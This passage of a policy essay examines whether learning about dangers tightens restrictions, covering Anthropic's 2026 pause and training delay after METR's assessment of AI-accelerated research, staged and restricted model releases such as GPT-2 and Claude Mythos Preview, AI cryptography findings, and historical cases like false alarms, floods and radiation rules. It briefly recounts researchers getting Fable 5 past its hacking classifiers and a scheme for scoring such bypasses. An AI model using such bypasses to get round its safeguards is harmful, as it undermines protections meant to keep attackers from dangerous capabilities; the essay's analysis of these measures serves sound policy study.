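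Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no obstacle to further acceleration.

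METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines, so a doubling measured against one isn't necessarily a doubling against the other. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In a separate assessment of the company's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

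Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He argues that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to speed up. That would be an information hazard, but the company itself decides which facts are hazardous. METR was still freer than the US Bureau of Mines was when it studied leaded petrol, because METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where the redactions affected them.

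Within days, Anthropic reached its own verdict that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this judgment on the models it expected to have as well as those it had already observed. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company, which was about to sell shares to the public, amended its registration statement on 10 November. Anthropic disclosed its judgment in that filing.

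Judging by expected models is more cautious because, when progress is fast, a company that waits for complete measurements will learn that it crossed a threshold only after building something well beyond it. But under the 2023 policy, a company that reached a threshold without the required safeguards had to stop, whereas under version 3, Anthropic could report that it had met the threshold and decide for itself what to do next.

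### The measures of 30 November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. It combined measures that the company had already taken with a proposal for a law:

| What it affects | Terms |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Anthropic has paused it until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic has delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress |
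| Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Anthropic waits 14 days after training; work on safety, alignment and security is exempt |
| A legal waiting period for all frontier developers | Amodei asks Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend |

The release pause and the training delay concern different models and have different reasons, though Johnson (2026) treats them as one in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic paused general releases because it found that its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It also restricted its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

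Amodei wanted the training delay to allow time to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted it, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These changes make the delay more credible, because a company that only wanted to look careful would have less reason to reassign some of its most senior researchers.

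Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The 14-day wait is much shorter, and he described it as an experiment that might be extended. During the wait, people can study a new model before it helps build the next one, while capability research continues with older models.

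### Why Amodei still opposes a full pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

That is still an if-then commitment, but a much vaguer one than the 2023 promise. It includes no test or threshold, and it gives no one outside the company the authority to decide that the condition has been met. To meet the condition, someone would have to persuade the leaders of a company worth more than a trillion dollars that its main product can't be made safe.

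The original promise survives mainly in the law that Amodei wants Congress to pass. He proposed five principles for it: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. For the last of these, he considered limiting the computing power used for AI research, but preferred to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic set itself a very similar rule in 2023 and dropped it in February, but now wants it to apply to every developer.

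This fits the argument for version 3.0 that some safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them. The proposed waiting period is a simple form of the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo derived in theory. But until Congress acts, other developers are free to do what Anthropic is asking it to forbid. Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it proposes for the industry.

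### Competitors and critics

OpenAI published its own proposals for pacing AI on the same day. Google, one of Amodei's main competitors, continued to release models, with four frontier versions of Gemini 4 since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind promoted Gemini by crediting its rapid progress to self-improvement, the process that Amodei wanted Congress to slow down.

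Some critics thought Amodei was asking for too much control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expected that rules only rich companies could afford to follow would protect them from new rivals. This second objection is weaker against a waiting period that applies only to frontier models, which are expensive to train anyway. The first is harder to answer, because a regulator with the power to extend the wait could use that power for political reasons.

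Others thought he was offering too little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date and that the company alone will decide when it is ready to start. Anthropic also continued to release new versions of its top models, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 coming out on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He objects that the company speeds up the race by racing to stay in front so that others will copy its good practices.

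Outside evaluators could address part of the complaint about secrecy. By late November, Anthropic had given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to its employees'. If these evaluators are free to publish their findings, they could in principle confirm when pretraining starts and whether staff keep to the 14-day wait.

### What moved the rules in late 2026

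The order of events helps to separate the causes of the training delay. Anthropic disclosed in a filing of 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, as Tech Trenches notes. The decision therefore came before METR's report, the November elections and the sale of shares. Neither the election results nor METR's published findings can have caused it, although Anthropic had seen the same internal data as METR. The summer's incidents and the faster progress that Amodei described in September had both happened by then. New knowledge probably influenced this decision more than it influenced any other change in Anthropic's rules since 2023.

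Public pressure is the main alternative explanation. Employees of several developers had signed a petition for a slower pace, and the incidents were in the news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting in evaluators. By the end of November, Anthropic had gone somewhat further. Announcing the delay in a long essay that asked for legislation also made political sense after an election in which many voters had turned against the AI industry. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority.

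Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. But it gives no support to the fear that shareholders would immediately make restraint too expensive. They may react differently if a competitor's model starts to take Anthropic's customers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes continuing pressure on the company to keep its safety values while meeting Wall Street's expectations.

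The rules of late 2026 are tighter than those of February but no harder to undo. Anthropic can end the release pause when it is satisfied with its classifiers, start training in January and drop the 14-day wait at any time. A law would remove that discretion and also bind OpenAI and Google, but not developers in China, who Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind American developers. He wants to protect that lead with export controls on advanced chips. A 90-day wait for each new model could use up a six-month lead after two models, although the real loss would be smaller because research would continue with older models during each wait.

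## Access to dangerous AI capabilities: from GPT-2 to cryptography

A developer that has trained a model can publish the weights for anyone to download, sell access through its own servers, limit access to a few selected organisations or keep the model to itself. Developers have mostly restricted access when they first noticed a danger and widened it again within months, usually without finding that the danger was smaller than they had thought. This conflicts with the ratchet claim, which implies that developers would admit fewer people as they learned how much damage a model could do.

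### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text with realistic paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. It released two middle sizes in May and August, and the largest in November. OpenAI's report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

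After nine months, OpenAI listed five findings about GPT-2 (Synced, 2019). People found the model's text convincing, others could retrain it for misuse, and its output was hard to detect. OpenAI also thought researchers needed standards for studying bias. The only reassuring finding was that OpenAI had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

It was also weak evidence, because the public had only had access to the smaller versions. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. That autumn a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew them.

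The better argument for release was that withholding the model no longer kept the capability from anyone determined to have it. In August, two Brown University graduate students had published their own copy of the full-size model, which took about $50,000 of computing to train. Other groups had released larger models by November. OpenAI itself noted that motivated people could replicate a language model without its help.

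GPT-2 seems to have done little harm, so the fears about it in February 2019 were largely a false alarm. But OpenAI had not found that convincing machine-written text was safe, and that August it wrote that the problems of large models were "going to grow, rather than diminish, over time" (OpenAI). Releasing GPT-2 was probably right, because by the time OpenAI did so, one more such model added little danger.

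### Open weights and irreversible release

A company that offers a model through its own servers can cut off a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, people can copy them, run them privately and train them further, so it can no longer withdraw access. The reasoning about irreversible choices implies that a developer should want stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before selling access.

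Developers have nevertheless published the weights of models far more capable than GPT-2. OpenAI itself did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which has about 75 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI had learned something from GPT-2 about what to test. Before the release, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. They judged that even this copy stayed below the company's "high" threshold for danger.

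This was better evidence than a few months without reports of harm, because the researchers looked for the harm themselves. But they could test only the training methods known at the time. If someone later finds a better way to bring out a dangerous ability, OpenAI cannot recall the copies.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

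Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic meant this restriction to be temporary. It expected such abilities to spread soon, and it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs. The delay could make a later release safer by giving partners time to repair flaws that attackers might otherwise use.

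A developer has commercial reasons to exaggerate how powerful its model is, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can exploit flaws, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at one simulation, while every other model failed all ten.

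The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

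Anthropic was therefore right to be alarmed about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, but less clearly right about its ability to find them. Epoch AI's estimate also suggests that the restriction could have been useful until around November 2026, when other developers' best models would match Mythos Preview if they kept to the earlier trend. The full interval for that date runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

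### Claude Fable 5 and the June shutdown

Anthropic opened this class of model to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing that it was too dangerous for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlights how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. By then Anthropic had built better safeguards and considered them strong enough, but nobody had found that the hacking ability was less dangerous than it looked in April.

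The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, but they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks nobody can make such safeguards perfect, and aims to make any remaining method so slow and costly that the company can catch it before people use it widely.

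Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

Access changed as follows during the year:

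| Date in 2026 | Who could use the hacking abilities with few or no blocks | Who could use a model of this class with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations | Nobody |
| 9 June | Members of Project Glasswing | The public |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 1 July | A set of American organisations | The public |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access | The public |

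The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The Amazon researchers had therefore found a real gap in the safeguards, but it gave people no ability unique to Fable 5.

If that is right, the controls were mostly a false alarm, which the government corrected in 18 days. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and was losing customers while the controls lasted, so it had a strong interest in the result. It says government testers also found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The shutdown did leave one restriction behind, a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

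Anthropic could close both models to every user at once because it served them itself and had not published their weights. OpenAI lost that option for GPT-2 when it published the full model's weights in November 2019.

### How spreading abilities loosen the standard

After the shutdown Anthropic proposed a way to score methods of getting round safeguards, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Four questions determine the score:

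- How much does the method add to what people can do with existing tools, including weaker AI models?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can people find out about it?

Comparing a method with existing tools is a sensible way to assess misuse, but by that comparison the same method will look less serious every year as free models improve. Each developer can correctly say that its own release adds little to what is already available, even though all the releases together add a great deal.

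In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, because sophisticated hacking was becoming cheaper and easier to obtain (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)).

Five days later OpenAI said its new Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is compatible with OpenAI's 2023 promise to stop developing models that still posed a critical risk after safeguards, but only if the safeguards bring the risk below critical. Anthropic had also relied on new safeguards when it released Fable 5 in June.

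### The cryptography findings

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to pose but cannot be solved in a reasonable time. A method that solves one faster could expose bank transfers, private messages and software updates. For decades, cryptographers have expected powerful quantum computers to break much of today's encryption. The US standards agency, NIST, finalised the first replacements in 2024, and organisations are slowly moving to these "post-quantum" systems.

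In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing data, and another on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither put any system in use at risk. The HAWK attack cut the work needed to break the scheme's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, because a repaired version would have been too large or slow to compete. In this case, learning about the weakness closed off a risky option almost at once, before anyone depended on it.

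Anthropic was more careful with its next results, on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. In November it showed them privately to several cryptographers, but rumours spread. Mowshowitz's timeline, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), includes a post by the cryptocurrency founder Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed. Hoskinson published a scrambled form of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it, but somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning.

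Anthropic published the four papers on the evening of 30 November. A group of respected cryptographers found that the new attack would take more computation than known attacks, so it did not threaten the standards in practice. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) criticises the people who speculated before the experts had reported.

Other findings remain secret. OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered, in tests of models they had not yet released, that some cryptographic methods now in use online are flawed. The companies told the US government. On 2 December, the government urged a faster move to post-quantum systems but saw no immediate and widespread threat. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery.

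The National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly asked both companies to pause this research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted them to continue only with small, well-defined teams that coordinate closely with it. In some ways this is "like a secret regulatory regime", as VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The agency has mixed interests because it both protects American systems and breaks other countries' codes.

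On 5 December the companies published a joint statement that announced no pause (OpenAI). They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They would also move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The statement does not mention the NSA's request or any change in who does the research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treated the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests would continue.

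Anthropic published its findings in July but withheld later ones in December. The obvious difference is that people rely on the systems affected by the later findings. In this case, learning about a danger led the companies to restrict information. But they will have much less reason to keep it secret once organisations have replaced the vulnerable systems.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

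The joint statement cites the MIT mathematician Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports withholding a dangerous discovery while people fix the affected systems, but opposes slowing the research that produces such discoveries. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies, so if American researchers stop, others may find the same weaknesses and keep them secret.

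Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument can be judged without trusting her. It depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her, though both have unreleased models that few others can match. If rivals are a year behind, a pause would not expose the public to them for some time, and it would leave fewer secrets that could leak. But defenders who did not know a system was weak would also lose a year they could have spent replacing it.

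Her argument is weaker against the NSA's reported request. Small, coordinated teams could still find weaknesses, and keeping the results within those teams is close to the careful disclosure she recommends. The main loss would be outside review. Independent cryptographers could tell the public that the November papers broke nothing in use, but nobody outside a small circle can check what the companies and agencies say about the secret findings.

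### Capabilities that have stayed restricted

After eight months, the public still has no access to the hacking abilities of Mythos models without the usual safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September, while Claude Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. But the restriction has lasted partly because it has loosened. The permitted group has grown from about 50 organisations to around 200, and individual security teams have been able to apply since October.

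Help with biological weapons is a better example for the ratchet claim. Anthropic has blocked it with special classifiers since May 2025. These first covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. In June 2026, with Fable 5, the company began sending most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model because it was no longer certain that the narrow block was enough.

One reason was a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this kind of virus in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, yet they did better than specialised programs. The company saw that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and learning this led directly to a tighter rule.

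The possible harms and benefits help explain why access to biology capabilities became more restricted while access to hacking capabilities grew. Software companies need to find their own flaws and can often send out a fix within days. A new vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute, and very few honest customers need detailed help with a biological weapon. Under the threshold rule, a small benefit and an enormous possible loss justify blocking access even when misuse is unlikely.

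The wider block on ordinary biology does much more harm because it also stops people who are developing medicines. Anthropic immediately said it wanted to narrow this block and planned to let selected researchers use the model without it. The ban on help with weapons is more likely to last, but eighteen months is a short test, and the ban binds only the companies that choose to enforce it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Encryption Scare* predicts that malicious hackers will eventually get abilities like those of today's unreleased models, through open weights or leaks. The same could happen in biology, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers.

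## What larger collections of cases show

Researchers have compiled collections of alleged false alarms, of technologies that somebody gave up, and of settlements founded before and after floods. None is a random sample of technologies, so the conclusions each can support depend on how its compilers chose the cases.

### Alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos. In all of them, somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. The editors had chosen cases of ignored warnings, so the volume alone is weak evidence that governments act too late and hardly ever restrict something harmless. The editors did ask industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

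In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation or a needless scare. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most came from a few works, several of them by critics of health and environmental regulation.

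A case had to meet two conditions to count as a genuine false alarm. Regulators must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner relied on international expert panels where they could, then on national bodies, and otherwise on their own reading of the journals. Their list divides as follows:

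| Their judgment | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
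| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The list of 88 cases includes only alarms that somebody had complained about, and more than a third of them are unresolved, so the share that were false alarms (four, or less than 5%) can't be treated as a false alarm rate. Hansen and Tickner judged 32 cases to be either a real risk or a false alarm, and one in eight of those was a false alarm. If regulators had acted in a quarter of the uncertain cases and the danger in those turned out not to exist, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 12.

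Two of the four genuine cases led to no restrictions. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant more maize because they expected a plant disease to return in force. In 1976 alarm about a swine flu that never spread led the government to take a new risk by setting out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and some died as a result.

The other two false alarms did restrict products, but in both cases later evidence led to looser rules, as it did for recombinant DNA. The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. It dropped the requirement after scientists found that the mechanism in rats appears not to apply to people. American regulators also withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after studies found ill effects in animals. From 1983, after a reassuring review by the World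 Health Organization, they gradually allowed companies to irradiate spices, fruit, vegetables and meat.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. The main objection is that banning an option limits the evidence that it was safe. Hansen and Tickner note that people often describe saccharin and food irradiation as among the most tested hazards ever, and that testing may be why they could be identified as false alarms. The regulator in the earlier example of 100 options found most of her mistaken closings only by testing again. Without the second test, those safe options would have stayed closed, and a reviewer using Hansen and Tickner's rules would have classified them as uncertain.

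A company has less reason to study a product it can't sell, and doctors can't follow the health of people who never used it. The standard of proof for safety is also high. By 2013 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. But the uncertain cases could just as well include real dangers, since harm can go unmeasured for decades even when a product is permitted, as it did with leaded petrol.

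The classification also involves judgment, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge. They count monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. They point out that nuclear power would fit equally well among the unregulated alarms, because no law stopped American companies from building reactors. But even a generous recount would leave many real dangers among the supposed false alarms. The review is good evidence against the view that most disputed precautions were mistakes, but much weaker evidence for the direction part of the ratchet claim, because it does not count the options that opened as people learned more.

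### Technologies that people gave up

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that many at the time thought inevitable. His longer list had about 160 candidate cases, but he cautioned that many needed much more investigation.

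That uncertainty makes it impossible to calculate how often knowledge of harm was the reason. Most technologies have several drawbacks at once, and the person who cancels a project may mention only one. In 1961, for example, President Kennedy cancelled the American programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft after about 15 years and $1 billion. Those involved knew that a crash could scatter radioactive material, but the reason Kennedy gave was that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. By then, missiles could also do much of the same job. One researcher could reasonably record this as restraint and another as a failed project. Early electric cars are a similar case, because weak batteries helped petrol cars to win, but social attitudes may also have helped.

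People also give up technologies because of what they learn about feasibility. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within a year 19 European countries had signed a ban on cloning humans. Most of the moral objections were much older, but governments acted because they had learned that someone might soon be able to clone a human.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes projects that were just too expensive, and probably mirror bacteria too, since the biologists who gave them up had little to gain and would have shared the danger.

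*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from case studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger on geoengineering, human challenge trials and nuclear power. In the first two fields, people have often held back without any new finding of harm. In 2021, for instance, Harvard researchers had to call off a balloon flight in Sweden that would have tested equipment for research on cooling the planet. The flight would not have released any particles, but its opponents, who included representatives of the Sámi people, objected to where such research might lead.

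In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers, which can show quickly whether a vaccine works. Supporters proposed such trials early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but Britain began the first one only in 2021, when vaccines were already in use. Doctors hesitated mainly because of a long-standing principle against exposing healthy people to serious harm. They were more concerned because the disease was new, but the principle did not come from evidence that challenge trials were dangerous.

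The decline of nuclear power in the United States seems to have begun before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, although many people date it to the accident. This makes it a weaker example of learning than it first appears. By September 1974, according to Hansen and Tickner, utilities had delayed 57 of their 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11 more. Inflation had made it expensive to borrow money for construction, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. But cost is hard to separate from knowledge of harm, because safety requirements were part of what made reactors expensive.

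Catalogues of restraint can miss dangerous ideas that companies dropped privately without leaving a record. They also leave out technologies that people pursued despite known dangers, and nobody can work out how often knowledge leads to restraint without counting those. The catalogues do show that people don't always build whatever would give them an advantage, but they can't show that learning was usually what stopped them, which the generality part of the ratchet claim requires.

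### How long caution lasted after floods

The Czech flood study is better suited to measuring persistence. It did not select villages for being cautious or reckless, and it compared them with random points on the map. It measured where people founded new settlements, not whether existing villages moved away from the river.

The seven floods came in 1118, 1342, 1432, 1501, 1655, 1784 and 1845, at least 61 years apart. The extra caution lasted only about a generation, so it had always faded long before the next great flood. Fanta and colleagues also looked at the third and fourth generations after each flood and found no further significant change, so caution did not return until the next flood.

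One result fits the ratchet claim better. In the region around the Vltava, settlements founded after floods typically sat higher above the water in later centuries than in earlier ones. This could mean that some of what people learned from floods accumulated, but people in the modern period may simply have been settling hillier country. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, they built about 10–15% of new settlements in flood zones even after major floods, as the population grew and safer land ran short.

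Chroniclers described the great floods, but Fanta and his co-authors conclude that these records had no effect on what ordinary communities did. They suggest that people need a reminder about once a generation. Their findings weaken the argument that modern caution will last because modern societies keep written records. The Montreal Protocol's regular scientific reviews are a stronger safeguard, because they take place whether or not anything has gone wrong.

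### Radiation limits and the regulatory ratchet

Critics of nuclear regulation have long complained of the opposite problem. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen wrote of "regulatory ratcheting", in which safety requirements for reactors kept tightening and never loosened. Much of the dispute concerns the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle. For about 50 years the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required companies to keep radiation as far below the legal limits as is reasonable. The limits are 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem a year for a member of the public.

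ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small. By a standard estimate, 10 rem gives about one person in 100 a cancer they would not otherwise have had, so the model implies that 1 rem does this to one person in 1,000. Testing this directly is nearly impossible, because about 40% of Americans develop cancer anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of 1 rem, researchers would need to compare about 3.8 million people who received that dose with 3.8 million who did not.

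Under ALARA, requirements can become stricter because protection gets cheaper, even if scientists learn nothing new about radiation. The NRC values avoiding one person-rem, which is one rem received by one person, at $5,200 in 2014 prices. Suppose a shield would prevent 10 person-rem. At $100,000, it costs $10,000 per person-rem, so it isn't worth buying. If manufacturers find a way to make it for $50,000, it costs $5,000 per person-rem and becomes a reasonable requirement.

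The word "reasonably" in ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") also caused trouble. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, thinks the principle was a fair idea but forced companies to take increasingly strict measures, according to WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit with a second rule requiring motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable.

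Tighter rules therefore don't prove that knowledge of harm led to them, because cheaper equipment, cautious inspectors, lawsuits and public fear can lead to tighter rules too. Knowledge of harm can also grow without a rule becoming tighter. In 1990, after new studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors had raised the estimated risk of cancer, the international commission on radiation protection recommended limiting workers to an average of 2 rem a year. Many countries adopted that limit, but the United States kept its limit of 5.

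In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear model, which his order said lacked a "sound scientific basis" (AIP). The agency published its proposal in July 2026. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the NRC kept the linear model. It had reached the same conclusion in a review between 2015 and 2021, and little new evidence had appeared since. But it proposed to remove ALARA and require specific precautions as doses rise, such as training for workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem.

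The ordinary dose limits would stay the same, but there would be more exceptions. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year, as long as the total over five years did not exceed 25 rem. Companies could also apply for higher dose limits for the public in particular cases.

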